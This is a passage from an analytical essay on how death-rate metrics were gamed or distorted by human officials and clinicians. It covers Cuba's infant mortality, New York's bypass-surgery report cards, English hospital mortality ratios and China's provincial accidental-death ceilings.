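Their main estimates are 9.04 and 10.11, which would mean that between 414 and 549 early neonatal deaths were missing from the official count. That is a quarter to a third of the late fetal deaths Cuba reported. (Gonzalez and Gilleskie give 33 to 50 percent, which matches their numbers only as a share of the corrected total.)

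The prediction is the weaker of the two methods. It rests on 22 countries, and the conditions it uses explain only 22 percent of the variation in their ratios, so the resulting rate could be anywhere from 7.51 to 12.31. The European range is simpler, but it assumes that Cuba's true ratio could not be higher than Spain's, which a defender of the Cuban figures would dispute. Other evidence makes a high ratio look unlikely. World Health Organization (WHO) averages for Latin America and the Caribbean in 2004 show slightly fewer late fetal deaths than early neonatal ones, and Cuba's ratio was above 4 in every year from 1996 to 2012, so 2004 was not unusual for Cuba.

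Late abortions are the best innocent explanation for Cuba's high ratio of late fetal to early neonatal deaths. Abortion is common in Cuba, and if hospitals counted late ones as fetal deaths, the ratio would rise without any misreporting of newborns. But Cuba states that it follows the WHO's definitions, which Gonzalez and Gilleskie understand to exclude abortions. With 271 early neonatal deaths, even Spain's ratio would imply only 821 late fetal deaths, so abortions would have to account for the other 854, about half of the total. Some of these may well have been abortions, and if so, the corrected rates are too high.

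### Chile's higher rate

Donoso and Carvajal, two obstetricians in Santiago, largely accepted Cuba's 2015 figures and asked why Chile's infant mortality was higher, at 6.87 per 1,000 compared with Cuba's 4.27. They found plausible medical reasons for much of the difference.

Birth defects accounted for about 62 percent of the gap in infant mortality between Chile and Cuba, killing 25.7 babies per 10,000 in Chile and 9.4 in Cuba. Cuba screens pregnancies for serious defects and allows women to end them, whereas Chile banned all abortion until September 2017. Chile recorded 59 infant deaths from anencephaly, a fatal brain defect that ultrasound easily detects, and Cuba recorded none. Chilean mothers were also older, and the risks of premature birth and birth defects rise with age. About 18 percent of mothers in Chile were 35 or over, compared with 9 percent in Cuba.

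Screening lowers infant mortality without making any newborn healthier, much as keeping children indoors lowered child road deaths. Parents do not end a pregnancy to improve a statistic, and many would regard the choice as a benefit in itself. But using the two rates to compare how well Chilean and Cuban hospitals treat newborns would give the wrong answer. Zylbersztejn, Gilbert and colleagues (2017), in *How can we make international comparisons of infant mortality*, suggest separating the effects of risks already present at birth, such as low birth weight, from those of what happens afterwards.

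In Cuba's case that would require trustworthy records of birth weight, which Donoso and Carvajal's own data give reason to doubt. Cuba recorded only 68 live births between 500 and 999 grams, while Chile, with twice as many births, recorded 1,016. Donoso and Carvajal say that Cuba may have failed to record such births, or that its programme to reduce low birth weight may have succeeded.

A successful programme should have reduced the number of moderately small babies too. Cuba's share of babies between 1,000 and 1,999 grams was three-quarters of Chile's, and its share between 2,000 and 2,499 grams was slightly higher. Its share of the very smallest babies, however, was only about an eighth of Chile's. These babies are the most likely to die within hours and the easiest to record as stillborn. At Chile's rate, Cuba would have had about 520 of them, roughly 450 more than it reported. That difference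 is similar to the 414 to 549 missing deaths that Gonzalez and Gilleskie estimated for 2004, though the match must be partly luck, because the years differ and some of these babies would have survived.

The Chilean comparison therefore explains much of why Cuba's rate was low, but the count remains suspect. The verdict on adversarial failure in Cuba is "damaging", with moderate confidence. The route was metric manipulation, since recording a death differently changes the reported rate without preventing any deaths. Gonzalez and Gilleskie concede that the data cannot show why the ratio was so high, so the motive is inferred from the targets and penalties. The official figures misled commentators, who often cited Cuba as a poor country whose health matched that of rich ones.

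Adversarial failure does not seem to have occurred in England and Wales. The government there also wanted fewer baby deaths, but the change in recorded births before 24 weeks made its figures worse.

Even using the corrected rate for 2004, Cuba's infant mortality fell 74 percent, from 38.7 per 1,000 in 1970 to 10.11. If officials were already hiding deaths in 1970, the true fall was probably larger in absolute terms. The corrected rate was still low for Latin America, close to Costa Rica's 9.4. Cuba also did well on deaths between 28 days and one year, which cannot be misreported as stillbirths. Its rate for these deaths in 2015 was 1.83 per 1,000, almost the same as Chile's 1.76.

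Low infant mortality also made cheating more effective. The low estimate of 414 hidden deaths comes to 3.3 per 1,000 live births. Hiding deaths at that rate would have lowered the 1970 infant mortality rate by less than a tenth, but it cut the 2004 rate by more than a third.

### Cuba's rate since 2018

The official rate has since risen steeply. The Pan American Health Organization's *Public Health Situation Analysis No2* (2026) gives 4.9 for 2020, 7.6 for 2021, 7.1 for 2024 and 9.9 for 2025. Chance cannot explain the rise from 2024 to 2025. Radio Cadena Agramonte's *Minsap reports results of the Maternal-Child Program for 2025* gives 68,051 births, so the rate implies about 670 deaths, up from about 505 the year before, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 34. In July 2026 the deputy prime minister gave a rate of 9.3, according to *Cuban Health Crisis Reaches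 Critical Levels* (Colon, 2026).

*Health Should Never Be A Casualty Of Politics* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the head of the WHO cited the 2025 figure in Havana in November 2026, when he called on the United States to end its fuel blockade. The blockade began in January 2026, so it cannot have caused the rise up to 2025. In 2023, González blamed shortages of staff and supplies and the emigration of health workers. Those shortages have since worsened, and *WHO director-general visits Cuba as healthcare system breaks down* (ABC News, 2026) describes hospitals without enough syringes, vaccines or anaesthetics.

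The rise suggests that the rate still responded to real conditions, even after years in which staff had probably been recording some infant deaths as stillbirths. Relabelling can hide only deaths close to birth. The ratio was also high for so long that the distortion may have been fairly steady, in which case the trend would be informative even though the level was wrong.

Part of the rise could also come from more honest recording. The government was once embarrassed by a high rate but can now cite one as evidence against American sanctions. González reports that deaths from conditions around birth doubled from 231 in 2018 to 469 in 2021, which could reflect either worse care or fewer infant deaths being relabelled as stillbirths. The ratio of late fetal to early neonatal deaths would help distinguish these explanations, because it should fall sharply if staff stopped relabelling deaths.

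### Counting deaths on both sides of birth

Gonzalez and Gilleskie propose judging countries by late fetal and infant deaths combined. Recording a newborn's death as a stillbirth would then not improve a country's figure, because the death would stay in the total. For Cuba in 2004, the reported total is 2,411 deaths (1,675 late fetal and 736 infant). Their correction, which uses the typical European ratio, changes the split to 1,261 late fetal and 1,150 infant deaths but leaves the total the same.

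Cuba's official infant mortality rate of 5.79 per 1,000 live births was close to the European average of 5.06. Including late fetal deaths raises the rates to about 19 for Cuba and about 9 for Europe. This comparison does not rely on an estimate of the true ratio, though it would be affected if Cuba's late fetal deaths included abortions.

This repair stops staff from distorting the metric at the moment of birth, whether on purpose or by mistake. It doesn't prevent manipulation elsewhere, such as recording a 510-gram fetus as 490 grams so that it drops out of both counts. Any rule that counts some deaths and excludes others creates a similar opening, as with China's seven-day limit for counting accident deaths or the codes hospitals assign to patients. But moving a death across the 500-gram line requires recording a false weight, which for most babies would have to be far from the true one.

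The extremal problem needs a separate fix, because a combined count that includes the very earliest births still depends on which of them a country registers. MBRRACE-UK publishes a UK count that adds stillbirths to deaths in the first 28 days and leaves out births before 24 weeks. This makes hospitals and years easier to compare, but babies born before 24 weeks account for more than a third of newborn deaths in England and Wales, and a hospital that learned to save babies born at 23 weeks would see no improvement in its count.

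## Published death rates for surgeons and hospitals

Countries are compared by infant mortality, but New York State has used deaths after coronary artery bypass surgery to compare individual surgeons by name. In this operation, a surgeon takes a blood vessel from elsewhere in the patient's body and uses it to carry blood around a blocked heart artery. The goal is for people with heart disease to survive, and the proxy is the death rate after surgery. The state health department is the regulator, and the surgeons and hospitals are the agents.

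New York began the programme in 1989, after administrative data had shown large differences in surgical results, according to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026). *Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Volume* recounts that the newspaper Newsday sued the state for the figures on individual hospitals and surgeons. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) dates the first release of hospitals' death rates to December 1990 and of surgeons' rates to 1992.

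### Observed, expected and adjusted deaths

A surgeon who takes the sickest patients will lose more of them, so the department publishes a risk-adjusted rate. New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) sets out the calculation. Hospitals send in about 40 facts on each patient, such as age and kidney failure. Statisticians work out which of these predict death and how strongly, which gives every patient a predicted chance of dying. The average of those chances over a hospital's patients is its expected death rate, and

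risk-adjusted rate = (observed rate / expected rate) × statewide rate

In 2015, 3.14 percent of bypass patients at Maimonides Medical Center died in hospital or within 30 days of surgery, compared with 2.11 percent at Buffalo General. But Maimonides had much sicker patients, whose expected death rate was 2.28 percent, compared with 1.25 percent at Buffalo General. Dividing each hospital's actual rate by its expected rate and multiplying by the statewide rate of 1.56 percent gives adjusted rates of about 2.1 percent for Maimonides and 2.6 percent for Buffalo General, so Buffalo General's adjusted rate was higher.

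*The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016), a review of 27 studies, reports that New York's risk-adjusted mortality fell 41 percent, from 4.17 percent in 1989 to 2.45 percent in 1992. The unadjusted rate fell only 21 percent, from 3.52 to 2.78 percent. By the formula above, the rest of the improvement must have come from a rise of about a third in the expected rate. Either surgeons were operating on much sicker patients, or hospitals were recording more of their patients' health problems.

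### What chance does to a surgeon's rate

A surgeon who operates on 100 patients, each with a 2 percent risk of dying, can expect 2 deaths, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 1.4 deaths. Among 140 equally good surgeons with the same caseload, about 19 would have no deaths and about 20 would have four or more, at least double the true rate. Purely by luck, the first group would be at the top of a league table and the second at the bottom.

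Arnot Ogden Medical Center performed 80 bypass operations in 2015 and one patient died, which gave it an adjusted death rate of 2.37 percent, well above the state average. Had that patient lived, the hospital would have tied for first place. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* gives adjusted death rates for 614 surgeons in five states, with a mean of 1.68 percent and a standard deviation of 1.98 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.3 points if every surgeon had operated on 100 patients, and 1.8 points if each had operated on 50. So luck could account for between under half of the variation and most of it.

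Lower mortality also makes the problem worse, because chance variation becomes larger relative to the death rate. With 100 patients, the standard deviation is about half the death rate when 4 percent die and about four-fifths of it when 1.5 percent die.

There are two standard remedies. One is *shrinkage*, the same kind of weighted average as in the correction for speed camera sites, here taken between a surgeon's own rate and the average for all surgeons. The weight on the surgeon's own rate is

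w = variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + variance due to chance)

Suppose that surgeons' true death rates average 2 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. For a surgeon with 100 patients, w is 1 / (1 + 1.96), or 0.34, so 5 deaths give an estimate of 3 percent instead of 5 percent. For a surgeon with 400 patients and 20 deaths, w is 0.67 and the estimate is 4 percent. The drawback is that a dangerous surgeon who operates rarely will look nearly average until more patients have died.

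The other remedy is a *funnel plot*, which shows each surgeon as a dot, with the number of operations along the bottom and the death rate up the side. Two lines, often about three standard deviations above and below the average, mark how far a rate could plausibly differ from it by chance. The lines get closer together as the number of operations grows. With an average of 2 percent, the upper line is at 6.2 percent for 100 operations and 4.1 percent for 400, so a rate of 5 percent could plausibly be chance after 100 operations but is a cause for alarm after 400.

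New York publishes confidence intervals, which serve the same purpose. In the 2015 table, only one of the 38 hospitals differed significantly from the state average. That was University Hospital in Brooklyn, where 6 of 36 patients died. Of more than 140 surgeons assessed for 2013 to 2015, only one was rated significantly better than the state average for bypass surgery alone, with 259 operations and no deaths, according to Innovate LI's *DOH*. Even that record could be luck, because a surgeon with average skill and average patients has about a 2 percent chance of doing 259 operations without a death, and there were more than 140 surgeons.

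The rankings did contain some information, however. Campanella and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein, which found that patients who picked a top-rated hospital or surgeon from the latest report had an adjusted death rate of 1.59 percent, compared with 2.78 percent for those who picked from the bottom quarter. A gap due only to luck would not carry over from one report to the next. Comparing large groups averages out much of the noise, so the top and bottom of the table can differ even when the order of any two surgeons means very little.

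The regressional failure seems contained in the official tables, where readers can see from the intervals that chance affects the rates, but it may still have done some harm. MDedge reports that Jha and Epstein found surgeons with low grades more likely to retire or stop practising, and some of them had probably just been unlucky.

### Turning away the patients who might die

A surgeon can lower a death rate by operating well or by refusing patients who are likely to die. Suppose 90 ordinary patients each have a 1 percent risk of dying if they have surgery, and 10 very sick patients each have a 10 percent risk with surgery and a 20 percent risk without it. If the surgeon operates on all of them, 1.9 die on average. If the surgeon refuses the very sick patients, 0.9 die after surgery and 2 die without it. The surgeon's death rate falls from 1.9 to 1 percent, but total deaths rise from 1.9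 to 2.9.

Perfect risk adjustment would remove the temptation to refuse very sick patients, because the expected death rate would fall along with the observed one. But suppose the statistical model underestimates these patients' risk, putting it at 5 percent, because it lacks things a doctor can see at the bedside that are not among the 40 recorded facts. Operating on everyone then gives 1.9 deaths against an expected 1.4, which looks like poor surgery. Refusing the very sick patients gives 0.9 deaths, the same as expected. Dranove and colleagues add that a cautious surgeon has reason to refuse even if the model is right on average, since a few unlucky deaths can ruin a reputation that a few lucky survivals would do little to improve.

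*Public reporting of surgical mortality* (Burack 1999) describes an anonymous 1997 survey of all 150 heart surgeons in New York State. Of the 104 who replied, 62 percent said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year, mainly because of public reporting. Yet 70 percent said their practice had not changed, so about a third or more must have given both answers. Perhaps they did not see turning away one patient a year as a change. Refusals were more common among surgeons with fewer than 100 cases a year, whose death rates are most affected by chance.

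The survey also found that high-risk bypass patients went without surgery more often than patients with a tear in the main artery near the heart, for whom the state did not publish results. That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because such a tear is usually fatal without surgery, so surgeons have less choice about whether to operate. The pattern is similar for angioplasty, the balloon treatment for blocked arteries. Robeznieks (2005) reports that almost 80 percent of the New York cardiologists who answered another survey agreed that publication had influenced their decisions about high-risk patients.

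### Did patients gain?

Surveys cannot show whether anyone died as a result. Most early studies could not either, because they followed only people who had surgery and so left out anyone who was refused it. Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by also studying everyone over 65 on Medicare who entered hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, about 1.8 million people. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little control over who arrives with one. The researchers compared trends in New York and in Pennsylvania, which began publishing similar reports in 1992, with trends in other states.

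They judged how ill patients were by the cost of their hospital care in the year before. Between 1990 and 1994 that cost fell by 7 percent for bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania but stayed level in other states. For heart attack patients it rose by similar amounts everywhere. So surgeons were choosing healthier patients from a population that was not getting healthier. Better or more generous recording of risk factors therefore probably explains part of the steep rise in New York's expected death rate, although the years and age groups do not match exactly and earlier hospital costs are a crude guide to risk. In Burack's survey, 40 percent of surgeons named gaming of the risk factors as the part of the system most in need of improvement.

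The reports led to slightly more bypass operations on heart attack patients. All the extra operations were on healthier patients, who gained little. Patients who had been in hospital during the previous year did worse. About 2 more in every 100 returned to hospital with heart failure within a year, compared with a baseline of 9.4 in every 100, and slightly more had another heart attack. The death rate in this group rose by 0.8 percentage points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in the other.

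When Dranove and colleagues counted only bypass patients, as earlier researchers had, the reports appeared to save lives, with deaths within a year falling by about 1 percentage point. The same records could therefore support either conclusion, depending on which patients were counted.

The researchers estimate that sicker patients had 1.3 to 1.9 fewer bypass and angioplasty procedures per 100 people, yet heart failure readmissions rose by about 2.1 per 100. The drop in procedures alone cannot explain the whole rise, and the researchers suggest that delays and other changes in care did much of the damage. Something unrelated to the reports could also have changed in the two states, although the result for sicker patients held when the comparison was limited to neighbouring states. The study covers at most the first four years, and it found one clear benefit, that sicker patients increasingly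 went to teaching hospitals.

The case for the reports rests partly on a 1998 study of elderly patients by Eric Peterson and colleagues, which found that deaths after bypass surgery fell by 33 percent in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19 percent nationally. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* adds that the share of New Yorkers going out of state for the operation fell from 12.5 to 11.3 percent, and that elderly heart attack patients became more likely to have it. Both of these findings are evidence against a mass refusal of patients. They are consistent with the work of Dranove and colleagues, who also found more operations, but on healthier people.

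Campanella and colleagues pooled ten studies of public reporting across several areas of medicine and found 15 percent lower mortality, with a confidence interval from 8 to 21 percent. Results varied widely across the ten studies, and 14 of the 27 studies in the full review compared the same hospitals before and after reporting began. Such comparisons cannot separate the effect of reporting from improvement that would have happened anyway. *cardiac surgery report cards comprehensive review and statistical critique* notes that heart surgery mortality was also falling in states without monitoring.

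Campanella and colleagues count an Ontario study as positive, although adjusted mortality there fell by 29 percent after hospitals began to receive their results in confidence and did not fall further once the results became public. In another study they reviewed, death rates after angioplasty were 0.83 percent in New York and 1.54 percent in Michigan, which did not require public reports. New York's patients were healthier, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for patients' other illnesses.

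Measuring deaths and showing surgeons the results probably helped. In *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, Hannan found lower mortality in regions with either public reports or a formal improvement programme, which fits the Ontario result. It is much less clear whether publication added anything. Cutler found that New York hospitals with poor ratings lost relatively healthy patients to competitors and then improved, but Jha and Epstein saw no effect on market share.

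The verdict on adversarial failure through patient selection is "damaging", at least in the early 1990s. Patient selection fits Manheim and Garrabrant's non-causal version of the cobra effect, because a surgeon who refuses patients is choosing among existing patients and favouring those whose risk the model overstates. Since 2006 the department has tried to contain the problem by leaving patients who were in shock before surgery out of its death rates, so that surgeons can accept them without fear for their ratings. The ratings therefore no longer measure how well surgeons treat these patients, who accounted for 610 operations, or 1 percent of the total, between 2013 and 2015.

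### How a hospital improves its ratio without saving anyone

England applied the same idea to whole hospitals. A *standardised mortality ratio* is the number of deaths divided by the number a statistical model predicts, multiplied by 100. A score of 100 is average, and lower is better. The model accounts for each patient's age, sex, main diagnosis and other illnesses, and whether the admission was an emergency. Most of that information comes from codes that hospital staff assign after reading the doctors' notes.

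Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom die, and the model predicts 50 deaths, so the ratio is 100. Coders then go through the notes more thoroughly and add diabetes or heart failure to 200 records. If the model raises the predicted risk of each of those patients by 5 percentage points, expected deaths rise to 60 and the ratio drops to 83.

A code for palliative care, meaning care for the dying, can lower the ratio even more. Suppose that 10 of the 50 patients who died had a predicted risk of 30 percent each, so together they contributed 3 expected deaths. If the palliative code raises their predicted risk to 90 percent, they contribute 9, and the ratio becomes 50 / 56, or 89. If the rules leave palliative patients out altogether, it becomes 40 / 47, or 85. Such rules are reasonable because a hospital should not look dangerous for looking after people who came there to die, but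 someone at the hospital decides which patients count as palliative.

The journalist Nigel Hawkes examined these codes in *The coding maze*, published by Straight Statistics. Dr Foster, a company that publishes the ratios, had listed Mid Staffordshire among England's most improved hospitals in its 2009 hospital guide, at about the same time as the official regulator was calling the hospital "appalling". According to the guide's data, patients with broken hips died there at less than a fifth of the national rate. The hospital attributed this to "substantially improved coding procedures".

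Nationally, the average patient had about three diagnostic codes in April 2005 and about four in June 2009. Hospitals applied the palliative code to 5 percent of deaths in 2007–08 and 11.3 percent by spring 2009, and some had used it for more than half of their deaths. Walsall's ratio fell by over 30 percent in three years, and its medical director thought palliative coding accounted for a third of the improvement. Basildon and Thurrock, which had the worst ratio in England in the 2009 guide, responded by recruiting more coders.

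Brian Jarman, the professor who developed the ratios, replied under the article that coding made little difference to how most hospitals compared with one another. He added that Mid Staffordshire and Basildon had both had high ratios while the regulator, relying largely on hospitals' self-assessments, rated them as good. Inspectors later visited both and found poor care. This is a strong reply, because the ratio had picked up real failings that the regulator's ratings had missed, but it does not explain the hip fractures.

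Jacques, Fotheringham and colleagues measured how much coding affected the national trend in *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* (2013). They applied one model to all five and a half years, so that a given illness always carried the same weight. The ratio fell 24 percent, from 112 to 85. Over the same period, the share of patients with other illnesses on their records rose from 26 to 35 percent. Without those illnesses in the model, the ratio fell 18 percent, from 108 to 89.

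About a quarter of the apparent improvement therefore depended on recorded illnesses. Some of that may be genuine, if patients were sicker. Better care does not explain all of the remaining 18 percent improvement. Death rates in the general population fell by about 10 percent over the period, and hospitals may have been admitting milder emergencies that doctors had previously treated elsewhere. The unadjusted death rate, which coding cannot affect, fell by 15 percent, from 4.7 to 4.0 deaths per 100 admissions. Mid Staffordshire improved faster than any other hospital and was the only one outside the funnel plot's limits.

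Funnel plots are less useful for the ratios themselves. Hawkes reports that about 40 percent of English hospitals fell outside limits that should exclude only 0.2 percent by chance. With thousands of patients per hospital, chance is not the main problem. The differences are real, but a funnel plot cannot show whether they come from the care or the coding.

Extra coding is causal Goodhart by metric manipulation, since it changes the ratio without affecting patients. It was adversarial where hospitals did it to improve their rating, but only a correction where they had recorded too little before. The verdict is "damaging" for a few hospitals, whose ratings could have wrongly reassured patients, and for claims about the national trend. If Jarman is right, it looks "contained" for comparisons among most of the other hospitals.

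### The part that held

Nobody in these disputes has shown that surgeons or hospitals hid many deaths. Deaths are most likely to be missed after discharge, because a hospital may not know that a patient died at home. In New York's 2015 figures, about 25 of the 130 bypass patients who died did so after leaving hospital. *Out-of-Hospital 30-day Deaths After Cardiac Surgery Are Often Underreported* compares the state's surgical records with and without official death records. The health department already checks the death records, and the newer English ratio that Jacques and colleagues used counts deaths up to 30 days after discharge, so this failure is "contained".

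The denominator failed in the death rates for New York's surgeons, and the risk adjustment failed in those for England's hospitals. The risk adjustment was also suspect in New York. In each case the people being judged controlled the part that failed, because surgeons decided whom to operate on and hospital staff decided what to record about each patient. In Burack's survey, 58 percent of surgeons said that they or an employee of theirs reported the data.

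Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting deaths among everyone with a particular illness, such as a heart attack, instead of everyone who has a particular operation. A surgeon who refused a patient would still be judged partly on that patient's outcome. California and Wisconsin published such reports in the 1990s, and the researchers found no robust evidence of patient selection there, although the reports may have been too imprecise for anyone to respond to them. Reporting by illness would not stop coders from making patients look sicker in the records.

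## Limits on accidental deaths for Chinese officials

In China, the officials whose promotion depended on the number of accidental deaths also supplied that number, and some of them seem to have adjusted it. This is the strongest evidence that people can game a death count. New York surgeons could refuse a patient, but a patient who died after surgery still counted as a death.

The goal was fewer accidental deaths, and the proxy was the number that each province reported. The central government was the regulator, and provincial and local officials were the agents.

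### A ceiling for every province

Until 2004, Chinese officials earned promotion mainly by delivering economic growth. In the American Economic Association interview *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), the economist Raymond Fisman says public pressure was building after fires and mine collapses that killed dozens of people at once. In February 2004 the State Administration of Work Safety, the national safety regulator, responded by setting a yearly "death ceiling" for each province.

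*The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) describes how the programme worked. The first target was a national reduction of 2.5 percent. Each province received separate ceilings for deaths in coal mining, agriculture, railways and several other industries. It also received ceilings for all road deaths, all fire deaths, deaths in severe workplace accidents (those that killed three or more people) and the total. Provinces reported their deaths every quarter, and the *People's Daily* printed the figures alongside the ceilings.

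Leaders of a province that exceeded its ceiling risked their promotions. In Fisman's example, a leader with a ceiling of 1,300 workplace deaths would face no consequences at 1,300 but would probably not be promoted at 1,301. Many provinces in turn set ceilings for local officials through "no safety, no promotion" rules. Guangdong adopted such a rule in 2005, and 20 of China's 31 provinces had one by June 2015.

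Reported deaths fell by about 45 percent between 2005 and 2012, or nearly 8 percent a year.

### Too few provinces just over the limit

Fisman and his co-author Yongxiang Wang divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling, for every year and category they could find. A ratio above one meant that the province missed its target. They then counted how many ratios fell just below one and how many fell just above it.

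If officials reported honestly, those two numbers should be about the same, because luck decides whether a close case ends up just under or just over the limit. A province with 1,300 expected deaths will typically have about 36 more or fewer. Safer roads and mines would lower the expected number, but no safety measure can control deaths precisely enough to ensure 1,300 rather than 1,301. Real improvement should therefore shift the whole distribution of ratios downward without creating a sudden drop at one.

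The distribution dropped suddenly at a ratio of one, the ceiling. Fisman and Wang's test estimates the distribution's height there twice, first using only the cases below the ceiling and then only the cases above it. For the overall total, the difference in logarithms was −2.72, which means that ratios just above one were only about a fifteenth as common as ratios just below it. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. All the other categories also had a significant drop at one.

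After three quarters of the year, there was generally no such drop at 75 percent of the ceiling. Coal was a partial exception, since many provinces had nearly used up their coal ceiling by the end of September. In the other categories, the drop appeared only in the last three months, when officials could see how close they were to the ceiling.

Officials could have produced some of this honestly. If a province was near its limit on coal mining deaths in November, they could order its mines to stop work until January, which would actually prevent deaths for a few weeks. But nearly 80 percent of the deaths were on the roads, and officials can't stop traffic when a province reaches its limit.

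The drop was smallest for fires and severe accidents, which Fisman and Wang think are harder to reclassify or conceal. They mention a mine collapse that journalists found out about even though the company tried to pressure victims' families into silence. Small numbers may also have contributed. The average province reported about 43 fire deaths a year, so one large fire could put it too far over the ceiling for officials to quietly adjust the count back under it.

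The overall total that officials reported averaged 94 percent of the ceiling, though they could have reported far fewer deaths. A very low figure might have attracted attention. It would also have made the next year's ceiling harder to meet, because the regulator based each new ceiling largely on the deaths reported the year before. Fisman and Wang estimate that reporting 10 percent fewer deaths lowered the next ceiling by 5 to 6 percent. They looked for signs that officials had inflated low counts to avoid a lower ceiling, and found none.

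### How a death left the count

Fisman claims that officials found room in the rules to change the numbers. "We are not claiming that deaths went unreported," he says in the interview. The rules left plenty of room because a ceiling applied only to deaths from particular causes, and somebody had to decide the cause.

A person injured in a road crash counted as a road death only if they died within seven days. Later deaths counted as natural. In 2007 the newspaper *Southern Weekly* described how this gave officials a reason to keep badly injured people alive for at least a week, especially towards the end of the year. The extra care may have helped some of those patients recover. For the rest, a few more days on life support lowered the province's count of road deaths without saving them.

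What counted as a workplace death was also open to judgement. In October 2007 the regulator issued a note saying that deaths at unlicensed firms counted, which suggests that some officials had been leaving them out. The note had no legal force. Many people also believed that local governments hid deaths from provincial governments, a stronger claim than Fisman's.

This was adversarial Goodhart by metric manipulation, as in Cuba, where staff probably recorded some infant deaths as stillbirths. The verdict is "damaging" because readers could no longer tell from the published figures whether a province had just met or just missed its target.

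The local promotion rules are harder to judge. After a province adopted one, its chance of exceeding a given death ceiling fell from 19 percent by about 10 percentage points, although the estimate is imprecise and only marginally significant. Local officials may have worked harder on safety. But the rule also gave them the same reason as their provincial superiors to want a low death count, which would have made it easier for the two levels to agree to report a false one.

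### Was any of the improvement real?

Fisman and Wang say they cannot rule out a real improvement in safety, because there were no reliable data on safety spending or industrial output to check the deaths against. The drop at the ceiling shows that officials adjusted some totals, but not by how much. For example, one province might cut its deaths from 1,500 to 1,320 and hide another 20, while a second stays at 1,500 and hides 200. Both would report 1,300, although only the first had fewer deaths.

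The figures were suspiciously low from the beginning. In 2005 the official workplace death rate was 1.8 per 100,000 people, almost the same as in the United States. Yet Fisman says in the interview that Chinese workers had been well over ten times as likely to die at work as Americans.

Coal mining provides the best evidence of a real improvement. *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* (Wright, 2021) concludes that the official figures almost certainly reflect a remarkable improvement since 2003, even allowing for false reporting. According to China Labour Bulletin's *Work safety*, coal mine deaths fell by 96 percent between 2005 and 2019, compared with about 77 percent for all work-related deaths. Cheating around a threshold could hardly account for such a large fall. But the same page reports that around a million miners lost their jobs in the 2010s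 and finds little evidence that mine operators care much more about safety than they used to. Some of the fall therefore came from having fewer people underground, and some of it could reverse if demand for coal recovered.

In *Where Are the Missing Dead?*, Liu (2023) compared provinces affected by the death cap with a control group and estimated that the cap reduced reported deaths by 33.8 percent. The whole decline came from sectors in which rival officials could not easily observe accidents. Chinese officials compete for promotion, so an official has a reason to expose a rival's false figures if outsiders can see the accidents. Liu's appendix shows no significant change in reported road deaths.

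That result applies mainly to large crashes, so it doesn't remove suspicion from the road figures as a whole. The road accidents in Liu's data killed about five people each, and about 94 people per province per year. Fisman and Wang's figures, for slightly later years, average about 2,280 road deaths per province per year. A crash that killed five people would be hard to hide from officials in the next province, but most fatal crashes are much less conspicuous.

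### Police counts and death certificates

China has two counts of road deaths. The police compile the official figures from their crash records, and the Ministry of Health makes a separate estimate from death certificates, which doctors complete for a sample of about 10 percent of the population. Hu, Baker and Baker compared the two for 2002 to 2007 in *Comparing road traffic mortality rates from police-reported data and death registration data*. The death rate fell by 27 percent in the police figures but rose by 8 percent in the ministry's estimate, and that rise was small enough to be chance. For 2007, the police reported 81,649 road deaths, while the ministry estimated 221,135.

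Part of this gap is innocent, because the certificates have no seven-day limit and so include people who died later. But *Examining Road Traffic Mortality Status in China* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2016) uses a standard correction of only 8 percent to convert a seven-day count into the more usual 30-day one. That would raise the police figure for 2007 to about 88,000, leaving a gap of about 133,000 deaths. To explain the rest of the gap, deaths after 30 days would have to outnumber deaths within 30 days.

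The two systems also cover different things. The police may leave out crashes that happen off public roads, and a 10 percent sample may not represent the whole country. Police forces also miss casualties in many places without targets. In western Scotland, one study found that the police had no record of 45 percent of hospital admissions for road injuries. These problems could explain a large, steady difference between the two counts, but they could explain why one fell and the other didn't only if they were getting worse.

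The death ceilings cannot be the whole explanation either, because the police figures began to fall in 2002, two years before the programme started. Hu and colleagues mention that other researchers suspect police forces were already under pressure to report progress. Reported deaths kept falling quickly under the ceilings, by 17 percent between 2005 and 2007.

*One outcome, many trends* (Li, He and colleagues, 2016) compared five sources and found that the direction of the trend after 2005 differed between them.

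| Source | Basis of the figures | Trend after 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Crash records | Falling |
| Global Burden of Disease study | Statistical model | Falling |
| Disease surveillance points | Sample of the population | Flat |
| Ministry of Health | Sample of death certificates | Rising |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Statistical model | Rising |

Huang and colleagues tried to decide between the police and the Ministry of Health by looking at other countries. Road deaths usually rise as a country acquires cars and then fall as it learns to manage them. They described this with the equation

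deaths per person = a × v × e^(−bv)

where v is the number of motor vehicles per person, and a and b are constants fitted to each country's data. Deaths peak when v equals 1/b. The police data give b = 16.39, which puts China's peak at 0.061 vehicles per person, in 2002. The health data give b = 5.74 and a peak at 0.174 vehicles per person, in 2012. In the 13 other countries they examined, the peak came at between 0.127 vehicles per person (Finland) and 0.369 (the United States). If the police were right, China got its road deaths under control with fewer than half as many vehicles per person as any of these countries.

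This favours the health data, but not decisively. The equation assumes that deaths rise and then fall, and for six of the 13 countries it puts the peak before 1970, earlier than any of the data. China also motorised late and could copy measures that richer countries had taken decades to develop, so its deaths might have peaked unusually early.

More recent figures suggest that the improvement was real but came later than the police reported. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Incidence trend of road traffic accident death in China, 2005−2021*, found that the death rate rose by 5.8 percent a year until 2011 and then fell by 5.9 percent a year until 2021. If so, the police figures showed a decline about nine years before it began, and the roads were becoming more deadly for most of the period in which the regulator published provincial results against their ceilings.

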